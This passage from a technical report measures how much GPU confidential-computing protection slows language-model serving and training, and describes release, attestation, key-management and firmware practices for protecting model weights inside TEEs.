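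The Mozilla test also overstates the delay that users of a well-run service would notice. Wang and colleagues report that the average wait for Qwen's first token rose from 395 to 504 seconds, but they sent five requests per second to a server that could complete about one, so requests spent nearly all of that time in a queue. The throughput figures are still useful. They show a loss of about 15 percent on a fully loaded H100, at least twice what Chrapek and colleagues found with a model of the same size. The two teams used different cloud companies and CPUs, and nobody can say which difference mattered without detailed profiling.

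The highest figures for a Hopper GPU come from Schambach and colleagues, who ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. They reported throughput overheads of 62.8 percent for single requests and 35 percent for batches of 64. But the time between tokens rose by 73.9 and 35.2 percent, which would mean smaller throughput losses of about 42 and 26 percent. They may have divided the lost throughput by the protected speed, as the Mozilla team did, rather than by the unprotected speed.

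The test conditions partly explain why even the lower figures are high. The model used 8-bit weights, which the H200 can read in less than 2 milliseconds, so an added delay of 1 or 2 milliseconds makes a large difference. Schambach and colleagues also used an early 2025 version of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program. Developers have since adapted it to protected mode, and Verma and Drean found an increase of about 1 percent with it and with other programs.

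The table puts the main results on the same scale.

| Study | GPU | Model and load | Serving software | Throughput loss | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request | vLLM 0.5.4 | 7% | 7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batches | vLLM 0.8.5 | 4 to 8% | 5 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mozilla | H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, overloaded | Not named | 15 and 17% | 18 and 21% |
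| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64 | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 26 to 42%, from latency | 35 to 74% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Two ordinary models | vLLM, 2026 | 13 to 14% | 15 to 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Two mixture-of-experts models | vLLM, 2026 | 25 to 28% | 33 to 38% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests | SGLang, standard | 34 to 39% | 52 to 64% |
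| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests | SGLang, modified | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The older Hopper results don't reliably predict the loss on Blackwell. Even within the Blackwell generation, Yin and Wang found that the loss grew with GPU speed, from about 10 percent on the RTX Pro 6000 to about 26 percent on the B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Still, the smallest losses on Blackwell are lower than most of those on Hopper, because the software avoids the blocking copies.

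Nvidia's own figures also show a small slowdown. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, advertises 98 percent of normal performance. The measurements behind that figure show losses of 1 to 7.5 percent with adapted software, and only 2 of the 14 results reach 98 percent. The measurements used a 397-billion-weight model that doesn't fit on one B300, so they include the slowdown from encrypting links between GPUs.

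### From lost speed to extra hardware

If protection reduces throughput by a fraction p, a service needs p/(1−p) more hardware to make up the loss, so the extra hardware grows faster than the loss itself. A service that needs 1,000 unprotected GPUs would have to add 31 GPUs for a 3 percent loss, 250 for a 20 percent loss and 639 for a 39 percent loss. The gaps reported by the Mozilla team need no conversion, because the difference divided by the protected speed equals the extra hardware required.

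Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25 percent extra capacity for similar servers with one H100, which would cover throughput losses of 13 to 20 percent. For a Blackwell GPU, this would often be too little with unadapted software but could be several times more than needed with adapted software, so a short test before the purchase can save a lot of money.

Operators may need a larger reserve of capacity to keep response times short. In the Mozilla tests, the protected Qwen server's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected server's rose until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without it. An operator who promises quick answers should therefore compare how many requests each system can handle within the promised time, not just their maximum throughput.

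### How to measure the loss

The published figures vary too much to substitute for testing the owner's model. The procedure below is based mainly on the methods used by Asad and Grunseid and by the Mozilla team.

1. Use one physical machine for both runs, with the same GPU, disk, driver and serving software. Change only the protected mode, which means the GPU's setting and the confidential virtual machine. The unprotected run should use an ordinary virtual machine, since a comparison with no virtual machine would add the cost of virtualisation to the result.
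2. Use the model, number format and software version planned for the real service. Apply CUDA graphs and other optimisations to both runs. Asad and Grunseid found that recording the prefill phase as a graph cut the wait for the first token by about two thirds at 16 requests, with or without protection. Applying it only to the protected run would hide part of the loss.
3. Choose prompts and answers with the same mix of lengths as real traffic. If the service moves conversation data between the GPU and CPU memory, include this in the test. In one test by Yin and Wang, restoring such data more than doubled the wait for the first token, from 405 to 935 milliseconds.
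4. Reboot before each run. Earlier programs can leave a protected GPU in a faulty state, and Asad and Grunseid once measured a loss of 16 percent for a workload whose real loss was 2 percent.
5. Raise the number of simultaneous requests in steps until throughput stops increasing. At each step, record tokens per second, the wait for the first token and the time per token. Include the slowest 1 and 5 percent of requests, which the Mozilla team could not report.
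6. Repeat the important measurements about five times and compare the medians. Asad and Grunseid found that single runs could vary by about 2 percentage points, which is too much to distinguish a loss of 1 percent from one of 3 percent.
7. Calculate the loss from total throughput over ordinary clock time. The usual GPU timer can return negative values in protected mode, and the debugging mode that gives detailed timings slows the system down.

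Unless a test saturates the server, it can miss a large loss of throughput. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 only 1.19 requests per second, protection reduced throughput by 1.1 percent. The protected system could keep up with that traffic, so the result is almost no use for estimating how many GPUs a busy service would need.

Power draw and GPU utilisation, the share of time the GPU is busy, help identify a badly configured system. If both are clearly lower than in the unprotected run at the same load, the GPU is probably waiting for the serving program. The operator should check whether the software moves the token copy to a worker thread and whether it records decode steps as CUDA graphs. With vLLM, a quick test is to switch off asynchronous scheduling; if throughput rises, blocking copies are part of the problem.

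A GPU that reports 100 percent utilisation, draws more power than usual and still produces fewer tokens is more likely to be in the faulty state that a reboot clears. Asad and Grunseid saw encryption take about 77 percent of one CPU core during large copies, but almost no CPU time during normal decode. Heavy CPU use for encryption during decode therefore suggests that the software is moving large amounts of data, perhaps weights or conversation data kept in CPU memory. The operator should then keep that data on the GPU, even if this leaves room for fewer simultaneous requests.

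## The slowdown with many GPUs and in training

Spreading a model over several GPUs causes a second slowdown, because Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs. Adapted serving software can remove nearly all of the delay between the CPU and a single GPU, but it can't speed up the encrypted links between GPUs. Operators can only divide the model so that less data crosses those links.

### How much protection slows the links

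Asad and Grunseid tested the NVLink connections among four B200s with and without protection. Protection cut bandwidth by 11 to 12 percent for transfers handled by the GPU's copy engines, which are circuits that only move data, and by 18 percent for transfers handled by its arithmetic units. In an all-reduce, which adds up partial results from all the GPUs and gives each GPU the total, the speed fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. In an all-to-all exchange, where every GPU sends different data to every other GPU, it fell from 149 to 130 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid put both losses at about 10 percent, but the speeds they report give losses of 16 and 13 percent.

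These losses stay roughly constant per byte, even when a larger batch sends more encrypted data. Protection slows small messages much more. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with protection and 3.7 without.

Encryption itself may cause little of that delay. Verma and Drean found that protection added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between B300s. It added 9 to 13 microseconds between H200s, even though H200s, like other Hopper GPUs, don't encrypt NVLink. They suspect the GPU's firmware does extra preparation for every exchange in protected mode. Nvidia doesn't publish that firmware, so outsiders can't easily confirm this or fix the delay.

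The loss of NVSwitch multicast also slows the all-reduce. The switch can normally add up the GPUs' results, but on Blackwell it is outside the trusted boundary and can't read protected data, so the GPUs have to add them up themselves. They usually do this by passing pieces of the results around a ring. With n GPUs, it takes n − 1 steps to add up the pieces and n − 1 more to distribute the totals, for a total of 6 steps with four GPUs and 14 with eight.

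### How the division of the model sets the cost

Tensor parallelism sends the most data, because it normally needs two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per decode step for Llama 3.1 70B. If protection adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each all-reduce, the step takes 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds longer. For a step that normally takes 20 milliseconds, throughput falls by 7 to 11 percent.

Other divisions need fewer exchanges:

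- **Data parallelism** gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and its own share of the requests. The copies don't communicate while serving, but in training they have to combine their updates.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU a run of whole layers. Activations cross a link only where one GPU's layers end and the next GPU's begin.
- **Expert parallelism** suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The GPUs hold different experts and send each token's activations to the ones it needs. This produces many small messages, which are the kind that protection delays most.

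Operators often combine these methods. A common choice for mixture-of-experts models is data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the rest. In one of Asad and Grunseid's own tests without tensor parallelism, protection reduced performance by 11 percent, so they understate the slowdown when they write that pipeline, data and expert parallelism have essentially none.

### Measured losses in serving

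The most detailed results are for MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion weights per token. Asad and Grunseid ran it on B200 GPUs with an adapted version of SGLang, handling 32 simultaneous requests, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. Protection reduced throughput by 3.6 percent in one set of repeated runs and 2.8 percent in another when they used tensor parallelism across eight GPUs. The loss was 1.5 percent across four GPUs.

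The four GPUs also produced 94 percent as many tokens as the eight. An operator with eight GPUs and enough requests would therefore produce many more tokens by running two copies of this model on four GPUs each, with or without protection.

MiniMax-M2.7 is an easy case, however, because its weights take up roughly 115 GB in the 4-bit format that Asad and Grunseid used and would fit on a single B200. A trillion-weight model wouldn't fit on four B200s even at 8 bits per weight, so its owner couldn't choose the narrower split.

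The length of the answers makes a large difference. The table converts the eight-GPU results into the average time the server needs per request, which is the answer length divided by the total throughput. (Each user waits much longer than this, because the server works on 32 requests at once.)

| Answer length | Unprotected | Protected | Added time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 150 ms | 176 ms | 25 ms | 14.4% |
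| 512 tokens | 223 ms | 248 ms | 25 ms | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 401 ms | 432 ms | 30 ms | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 809 ms | 818 ms | 9 ms | 1.1% |
| 2,048 tokens, repeated runs | 792–793 ms | 816–822 ms | 23–30 ms | 2.8–3.6% |

Single runs can be off by about 2 percentage points, so 3 percent is a safer estimate of the slowdown for long answers than 1 percent. With that correction, protection adds 23 to 30 milliseconds per request regardless of the answer's length, so the percentage slowdown is smaller for longer answers.

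Asad and Grunseid attribute the added time to encrypted all-reduces during prefill, when the GPUs exchange activations for the whole prompt, but a fixed amount of work at the start of each request would fit their results better. If the all-reduces were the cause, the added time should grow with the prompt. With prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024, protection added only about 17 milliseconds per request, a loss of 3.9 percent. With prompts of 32,768 tokens and 16 simultaneous requests, they found no loss. Whatever the cause, a service that mostly returns short labels or summaries should plan for a loss in the low teens of percent, while one that writes long answers can expect a few percent.

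The number of simultaneous requests matters less. With answers of 2,048 tokens, there was no measurable performance loss at 1 or 8 requests, and a loss of about 5 percent at 64 and 128.

Nvidia's own test ran Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, also with an adapted version of SGLang. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss rose from 2.0 percent at 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5 percent at 128, then fell to 4.6 percent at 256. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it stayed between 1.0 and 3.6 percent. For the unprotected runs, Nvidia turned off "symmetric memory", an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the loss compared with the fastest possible unprotected server may be larger.

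Losses are far higher with unadapted software. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights, on B300s with standard vLLM:

| Simultaneous requests | Loss on four GPUs | Loss on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

These figures include the slow submissions and blocking copies that already affect a single GPU, so encrypted links account for only part of the slowdown. But like the MiniMax results, they show a smaller slowdown when the model is split across fewer GPUs. Verma and Drean recommend running more copies of the model, each on fewer GPUs, especially for services that need quick answers at low load.

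Low GPU utilisation suggests that blocking copies, rather than encrypted links, are causing the slowdown. A GPU counts as busy while it handles encrypted traffic, so in the MiniMax tests with adapted software, utilisation was higher with protection wherever throughput was lower.

### Why longer prompts can raise or lower the loss

Asad and Grunseid also compared two ways of dividing the attention work as prompts grew longer. In one test, pairs of GPUs split the attention work for MiniMax-M2.7. In the other, which used Qwen3.5-397B, each GPU handled attention for its own requests, and only the model's experts were spread across the GPUs. Both tests used 256-token answers.

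| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split between two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

When GPUs split the attention computation, they exchange activations for every token of the prompt, so a longer prompt means more encrypted traffic. For MiniMax-M2.7, the time protection added per request grew from 23 to 96 milliseconds as prompts got longer. When each GPU computes attention alone, that traffic disappears. The remaining delay stays about the same or shrinks as the prompt gets longer, while the computation grows. For Qwen, the added time fell from 37 milliseconds at the shortest prompt length to 25 at the longest, although the unprotected time more than quadrupled.

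This explanation is plausible, but the tests used different models on different numbers of GPUs, with MiniMax on four and Qwen on eight. Asad and Grunseid also switched off some usual optimisations, which raised the losses in both tests. In their recommended configuration, MiniMax showed no loss with 32,768-token prompts even though eight GPUs split the attention, but its answers were eight times as long. An owner who expects long prompts has good reason to try data parallelism for attention first, but should measure both options.

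### Training on one server

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, calculates how every weight should change, and updates the weights. The calculations are large and run at full speed in protected mode, but the GPUs also exchange a lot of data.

Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200s with tensor parallelism. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, protection lengthened each step by 13 percent, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights, split across GPUs by expert parallelism, took 11 percent longer with protection. Verma and Drean measured larger slowdowns when they fine-tuned models on eight GPUs. The table shows how long a 90-day run would take with each slowdown.

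| Training test | GPUs | Step time | Throughput loss | 90-day run would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, 43B weights (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 1.11× | 10% | 100 days |
| Ordinary model, 41B weights, bf16 (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 1.13× | 12% | 102 days |
| Ordinary model, 41B weights, FP8 (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 1.24× | 19% | 112 days |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights (Verma and Drean) | H200 | 1.22× | 18% | 110 days |
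| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights (Verma and Drean) | B300 | 1.27× | 21% | 114 days |

At a 1.13× slowdown, a 90-day run takes about 102 days. A developer who can't accept a 12-day delay would need 13 percent more GPUs, or 1,300 more for a run that uses 10,000. This assumes that the extra GPUs speed up training in proportion, and that a large cluster slows down no more than a single server.

Verma and Drean also tested LoRA fine-tuning and measured losses of 30 percent for Llama and 32 percent for Gemma. LoRA reduces the arithmetic in each step, but the CPU still has to submit much of the same work to the GPUs, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. A developer who fine-tunes many versions of a model with LoRA would lose more speed than one who trains a single large model.

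Asad and Grunseid attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. But at the bandwidth losses they measured, encryption would make a step 13 percent longer only if the GPUs spent 60 to 70 percent of an unprotected step on exchanges. Slower submissions and the loss of in-switch adding probably also contribute. Gemma's 18 percent loss can't come from NVLink encryption either, because the H200s it ran on don't have it.

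The result for FP8, an 8-bit format meant to make training faster, is hard to interpret. Protection lengthened the FP8 step from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds. Asad and Grunseid argue that FP8 shortens the calculations but not the exchanges, so encryption affects a larger share of each step. But their unprotected FP8 step was slower than the bf16 step, which suggests that FP8 wasn't working well in this setup. Protection also added 3.5 seconds with FP8, compared with 1.85 with bf16, and encrypting exchanges of the same size shouldn't add nearly twice as much time. Their advice to use bf16 makes sense for that software, but a developer with a well-tuned FP8 system should run its own test.

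### An earlier study with much larger slowdowns

Some published figures for training overhead are far worse. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that protection made training steps on four GPUs 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tested.

The researchers studied data parallelism, in which each GPU trains a full copy of the model on different examples. The GPUs combine their gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, through all-reduces. To save time, the software starts sending the first gradients while the GPU is still calculating the rest, so it splits the gradients into many packets. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step. The researchers counted 4(n − 1) encryption and authentication operations per all-reduce with n GPUs, which makes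 4 × 3 × 142, or 1,704, operations per step on four GPUs.

The researchers emulated Nvidia's encryption of this traffic rather than measuring it, because Nvidia hadn't yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. These programs were slow, partly because the standard method of authenticating data processes it in sequence, which GPUs do poorly. The emulation closely matched a real protected H100 for language models, but that test used only one GPU, so no data crossed NVLink.

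Their result therefore doesn't match either generation of real hardware. Hopper avoids the slowdown by leaving NVLink unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it but lost at most 18 percent of its bandwidth in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Without protection, exchanges between GPUs took up no more than 2.6 percent of GPT-2 XL's training time, so losing 18 percent of the bandwidth would lengthen a training step by less than 1 percent. GPT-2 XL was also an extreme case because the GPUs had memory for only one example at a time, which left little calculation to overlap with the exchanges.

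Sending fewer, larger packets may still be useful. When Lee and colleagues increased the packet size from 44 to 430 MB, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9, and the four-GPU slowdown shrank from 41.6 to 3.03 times. Real GPUs also take a fixed extra time for each exchange, so this should help them too, though much less. Dividing the weights and gradients among the GPUs, called fully sharded data parallelism, raised the emulated training time by only 21 percent on two GPUs.

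### Beyond one server

Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and Nvidia all tested servers with at most eight GPUs, but developers train frontier models on thousands. Serving a model can also take many servers. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an unprotected deployment on 128 H200s, which would fill 16 eight-GPU servers. There seem to be no public measurements of protected training or serving at this scale. Results from one server can't replace them, because protected mode blocks the direct network transfers between GPUs that large clusters rely on.

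As a rough calculation, suppose many servers train the 41-billion-weight model from Asad and Grunseid's test, each with its own copy. The gradients take up 82 GB at 16 bits each, and in a ring all-reduce every server sends about twice that, or 164 GB, per step. At the 40 GB per second that Chrapek and colleagues cite for ordinary cloud machines, this takes about 4 seconds. A step normally lasts 14 seconds, so the servers could send most of the data while they calculate. At the 3 GB per second cited for confidential machines, sending takes 55 seconds. Each step would then last about four times as long as normal, and a 90-day run would take almost a year.

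A purpose-built cluster might be much faster. If the encrypted CPU channels of eight GPUs, at 3.5 to 10 GB per second each, worked fully in parallel, they could carry 28 to 80 GB per second in total. A server must receive as much data as it sends, so moving the gradients through these channels would take 4 to 12 seconds. The transfer could still overlap with the calculations if network encryption were fast enough, but Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck in training across servers. Developers could also combine gradients less often, but this changes how the model learns and may require more training.

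Estimates of the slowdown range from a small delay to a factor of four, which is too wide a range for planning a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Before such a run, a developer should test protected training with the same network and software, starting with two servers and then adding enough to measure how the slowdown grows.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin system would connect 72 GPUs in one protected NVLink network, so more exchanges between GPUs could avoid the slow route through the CPU. Nvidia advertises "near-unencrypted performance" for the whole rack, but the test results it cites come from a Blackwell server with at most eight GPUs. Even if the claim holds, a training run with thousands of GPUs needs many racks and would still depend on protected network transfers between them, which TDISP is meant to speed up.

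## Updating and studying a model inside protected hardware

Serving software for language models changes every few weeks, and someone has to approve each new version's measurement before the key service gives that version access to the weights. Researchers who want to examine the model have a harder problem, because a TEE that guards the weights well also blocks most of their tools.

### One change, from edit to withdrawal

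Suppose an engineer fixes a bug in the program that batches users' requests, and this program runs in a confidential virtual machine with the decrypted weights. The steps below combine the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the release process in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes a TEE system that summarises users' messages.

1. The engineer changes the code. Any new library joins the trusted computing base, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty system image and adding only what the program needs.
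2. Reviewers check that the new code can't send weights out of the TEE.
3. An automated system builds the program and packages it with its operating system. A second party repeats the build and compares the results.
4. The build system calculates the measurement that the hardware should report for this package.
5. The owner adds the measurement to the key service's list of accepted versions.
6. The operator starts new virtual machines with the new package. Each one passes attestation, receives the key and loads the weights. The operator then sends new requests to these machines and shuts down the old ones.
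7. The owner removes the old measurement from the list.

Most teams already review, build and roll out software in roughly this way. Protection adds the second build, the approval at the key service and the withdrawal, and it makes the review stricter.

Review probably takes the most staff time. If two reviewers each spend four hours on a release, a weekly release takes eight hours a week and a release every working day takes 40, which is a full-time job. A team that makes frequent changes can group them into a weekly release, as Meta does for its base system image. An urgent fix for an outage still has to pass the same checks, so the owner needs reviewers on call.

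The first audit of a whole system takes much longer. The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks of work auditing Meta's system in 2025. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that a separate audit by NCC Group took 115 person-days. Both audits covered parts that a weight-protection system doesn't need, such as anonymous message routing, but an owner should still plan for months of specialist work before launch.

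Teams usually keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. But if the key service still accepts the old version, an attacker who controls a server can start it and use any flaw in it to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. After an ordinary release, the owner might accept both versions for a few days. After a security fix, the owner should withdraw the old version as soon as the new one is running, even though the team can't then return to it.

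### Building the same program twice

A reviewer reads source code, but the hardware measures the finished package, so somebody has to show that the package was built from the reviewed source. A reproducible build makes this possible by always producing the same package, bit for bit, from the same source. Ordinary builds often produce different packages from the same source because they record the time, arrange files in varying order or download the newest version of a library.

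Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a build usually has three stages, all of which have to be reproducible: compiling the program, putting it in a container image and packaging that image for the TEE. They name Bazel as an open-source build tool that supports this. An owner who can't manage a reproducible build can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or use a program that an outside group has already built and checked. Some parts, such as GPU firmware, come only in finished form, so the owner can pin the exact version but can't rebuild it.

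Meta's system lacked such a process. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) found that Meta's staff compiled the bootloader by hand and stored it where a single developer could replace it unnoticed. In its example, a developer changes the bootloader to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. An attacker could then try variations of a malicious file until one matched, because 4 bytes allow only about 4.3 billion values. The altered bootloader would behave normally in every test, and Meta would approve its measurement along with the rest of the release.

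Trail of Bits recommended that two people from independent teams approve each measurement. One would take responsibility for the code change, and the other would confirm that the measurement came from an automatic, logged build of that code. Meta has since automated its builds, but Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes full reproducibility as still difficult.

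Meta has to convince outsiders that its software is trustworthy, so it publishes a record of each release and gives researchers the files. A model owner that builds the loading program and runs the key service has an easier task, because it only has to convince itself. The second build is still worth having because it protects against a dishonest engineer or a compromised build server.

### Settings that escape the measurement

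A program's behaviour also depends on settings it reads when it starts. If the operator can change those settings without changing the measurement, attestation proves much less than it appears to.

Trail of Bits found two serious cases in Meta's system before launch. In the first, the virtual machine set environment variables from a configuration file on a disk image that the operator's machine supplied. Programs read these named values at start-up, and one of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before its other libraries. An insider could put a malicious library on the disk image, point LD_PRELOAD at it, and run it with full privileges inside the TEE. The attestation would still pass because the measurement didn't include the disk image.

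The other case involved ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs. The auditors created a table describing a fake device and used the table to write to a chosen address in the virtual machine's memory, again without changing the measurement.

Meta's system is designed to protect messages, but either flaw would also expose weights. The key service would receive an accepted measurement and release the key, and the attacker's code could then read the weights from memory. Meta fixed the first flaw by allowing only harmless characters in the variables and rejecting dangerous ones, and the second with a bootloader that checks the tables. The audit also found that the servers running Meta's language models didn't verify the GPU's attestation. A weight-loading program with that fault might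 send decrypted weights to a GPU that isn't in protected mode.

A team must either include each setting in the measurement or leave it outside. Changing a measured setting requires a full release. Engineers can change an outside setting at any time, but the program must treat it as hostile and accept only safe values. A limit on batch size can stay outside if the program accepts only whole numbers within a fixed range. A library path, log destination or debugging switch belongs in the measurement. Trail of Bits recommends testing with deliberately malicious inputs, which would have revealed many of the 28 problems it found.

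### New weights and new code

New weights for an existing architecture don't need a code release. The owner encrypts them, stores the new key with the key service and allows software with the current measurement to receive it. Meta's approvals for models last for months, while its approvals for the base system image last for weeks.

This works only if the weights file contains nothing but data. Meta's system originally loaded models from Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. Trail of Bits warned that an engineer could hide malicious code in a model file, where reviewers would be less likely to notice it than in source code. Meta now uses safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their descriptions. Even then, a bug in the program that reads the file could let an attacker take control of it with a specially made file, so that program deserves a careful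 audit.

The generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose could probably stay unchanged for a new version of the same model, but not always for a new architecture. A model with a different kind of attention, or with experts where the old one had none, needs code for the new operations. The owner could send a description of the architecture with the weights and have the loader carry it out step by step. But a description flexible enough for any future model could also make the loader copy weights into the model's answer, so somebody would have to review each description as carefully as code.

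Anthropic's idea of leaving most of the serving software outside the TEE has a similar limit. The GPU kernels must read the weights, so the trusted part must control which kernels run. Even a faster version of an existing kernel needs approval, although the scheduling software outside the TEE can change freely.

Inference software also changes too fast for an owner to freeze it for long. Zhu and colleagues measured the H100 with vLLM 0.5.4 in 2024, and Asad and Grunseid used vLLM 0.22 in 2026. The changes that reduced the single-GPU slowdown from more than 30 percent to about 1 percent were still not standard in mid-2026. An owner who approved a loader with standard software at the start of that year and never updated it would have needed about 50 percent more hardware.

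The operating system needs updates too. Meta releases its base image weekly to include the latest Linux fixes, even when its own code hasn't changed. It packages the application separately so that reviewers can review only what is new, but loading a new version still requires restarting the virtual machine. Meta's list of separately approved items has twelve categories, including system prompts and a "runtime kernel cache", which presumably holds GPU code compiled in advance. An owner should therefore plan for regular code releases, which a stable loader can make smaller.

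### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The choice affects both security and the work of each release.

| Place | Convenience | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Least work, often with built-in checks for TEEs | An intruder in the owner's account, or the cloud company itself, can change the rules |
| A server the owner runs elsewhere | The owner must build and operate it | Mistakes in checking attestations, exposed network connection |
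| Inside the TEE | Hardest to build and update | Losing the key, letting a bad update take it over |

With the cloud company's service, the owner may only need to edit a rule to approve a release. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can edit the same rule to let themselves decrypt and download the weights. The service makes sense when the owner trusts the cloud company and mainly fears other intruders, but the owner should still require two people to approve any rule change.

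If the owner controls the server, the cloud company can't change the rules, but the owner has to check attestations correctly. Trail of Bits found that Meta's developers had made several mistakes in this kind of software. Their program accepted old attestations, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have reused a stolen attestation indefinitely. It also accepted any genuine AMD processor, including those whose signing keys attackers had already published. Meta now publishes a list of its approved machines. A key service that uses such a list is safer, but somebody has to update the list whenever the operator replaces a server.

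Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially dangerous models, and connecting it only when a machine needs the key. This suits a model that runs on a few servers that rarely restart. If 1,000 servers each restart once a week at different times, one of them needs the key about every ten minutes, so the key service would rarely be offline. Scheduling the restarts together would help, but a server that crashed between them would have to wait.

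Keeping the key inside the TEE meets RAND's condition for SL4, but many TEEs have nowhere permanent to store it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down. If that were the only copy, a power failure would permanently cut off access to the model. The owner would need several such TEEs at different sites, each able to pass the key to the others after attestation.

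Updating the key-holding program is even harder because each new version has a new measurement, so the old version needs a way to verify the new one before giving it the key. One solution is to build the public keys of several release managers into the program and require most of them to sign each new measurement. A majority of those managers could then approve a program that steals the weights, so the protection depends on their trustworthiness.

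### Firmware patches change which machines qualify

AMD and Nvidia regularly fix security flaws in their chips' firmware. An attestation from a chip with old firmware may come from an attacker who has used such a flaw, so the key service has to set a minimum firmware version and raise it over time.

Software that checks the firmware version on an AMD processor can use AMD's certificate for the processor's signing key. The processor derives this key from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware. Old firmware can't derive the key for a newer version, so the certificate proves the version. The version number that the firmware reports is unreliable, because an attacker who controls the firmware can report any number. Meta's software originally trusted the reported number, a mistake that Trail of Bits rated as high severity and Meta corrected.

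The harder problem for operators is deciding when to raise the minimum firmware version. If they patch 5 percent of their servers a day, the whole fleet takes 20 days. Raising the minimum on the first day would leave unpatched servers unable to restart after a crash. Waiting until the last day would let attackers exploit the old firmware for nearly three weeks after the flaw became public. An owner could instead patch the servers that run its most sensitive models first and raise the minimum for those models before the others.

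A server that already has the weights keeps them until it restarts, even if the key service's requirements have since changed. Meta restarts all its confidential virtual machines regularly, which limits how long an outdated one can run. Weight owners need a similar rule, or a second check while the server is running.

A firmware patch can also require a code release. In Meta's virtual machines, the program that checks the GPU accepts only the Nvidia firmware versions listed in its code. Accepting a new version means changing that program, which changes the measurement. The operator then has to coordinate changes to the firmware, the program and the key service's rules. Some firmware updates on Hopper servers are irreversible, so the operator should first test all three changes together on a few of those machines.

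### Loading and swapping models

Every restart loads the weights through the slow encrypted link between CPU and GPU. This matters most when a service has more models than its GPUs can hold and keeps swapping them in and out.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this case on one H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, each taking up 16 to 27 GB. The test allowed only one model in GPU memory at a time. Requests for all three arrived during 20-minute runs, and each answer was 50 tokens long. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41 percent.

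The delay also made the service miss more deadlines. With a 40-second limit, the protected system finished about half the requests in time, while the unprotected system finished 70 percent. With a 60-second limit, the protected system finished 70 percent and the unprotected system 85 percent. At 80 seconds, both finished more than 90 percent. The test is close to a worst case, because such short answers gave the GPU little work between swaps.

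Larger models take longer to load, but operators usually run them for longer too. Suppose an operator spreads a 1 TB model evenly over eight B200s, so that 125 GB crosses each link. Loading takes about 2.4 seconds at the unprotected speed of 51.6 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured. With protection, it takes 12.5 seconds at 10 GB per second or about 36 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. These protected speeds come from two of their tests, and Asad and Grunseid don't explain the difference.

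If a model runs for a time T between loads, and loading takes Lᵤ without protection and Lₚ with it, then

throughput loss = (Lₚ − Lᵤ) / (T + Lₚ)

leaving aside any slowdown while the model runs.

| Running time between loads | Loss at 10 GB/s | Loss at 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14% | 35% |
| 10 minutes | 1.6% | 5.2% |
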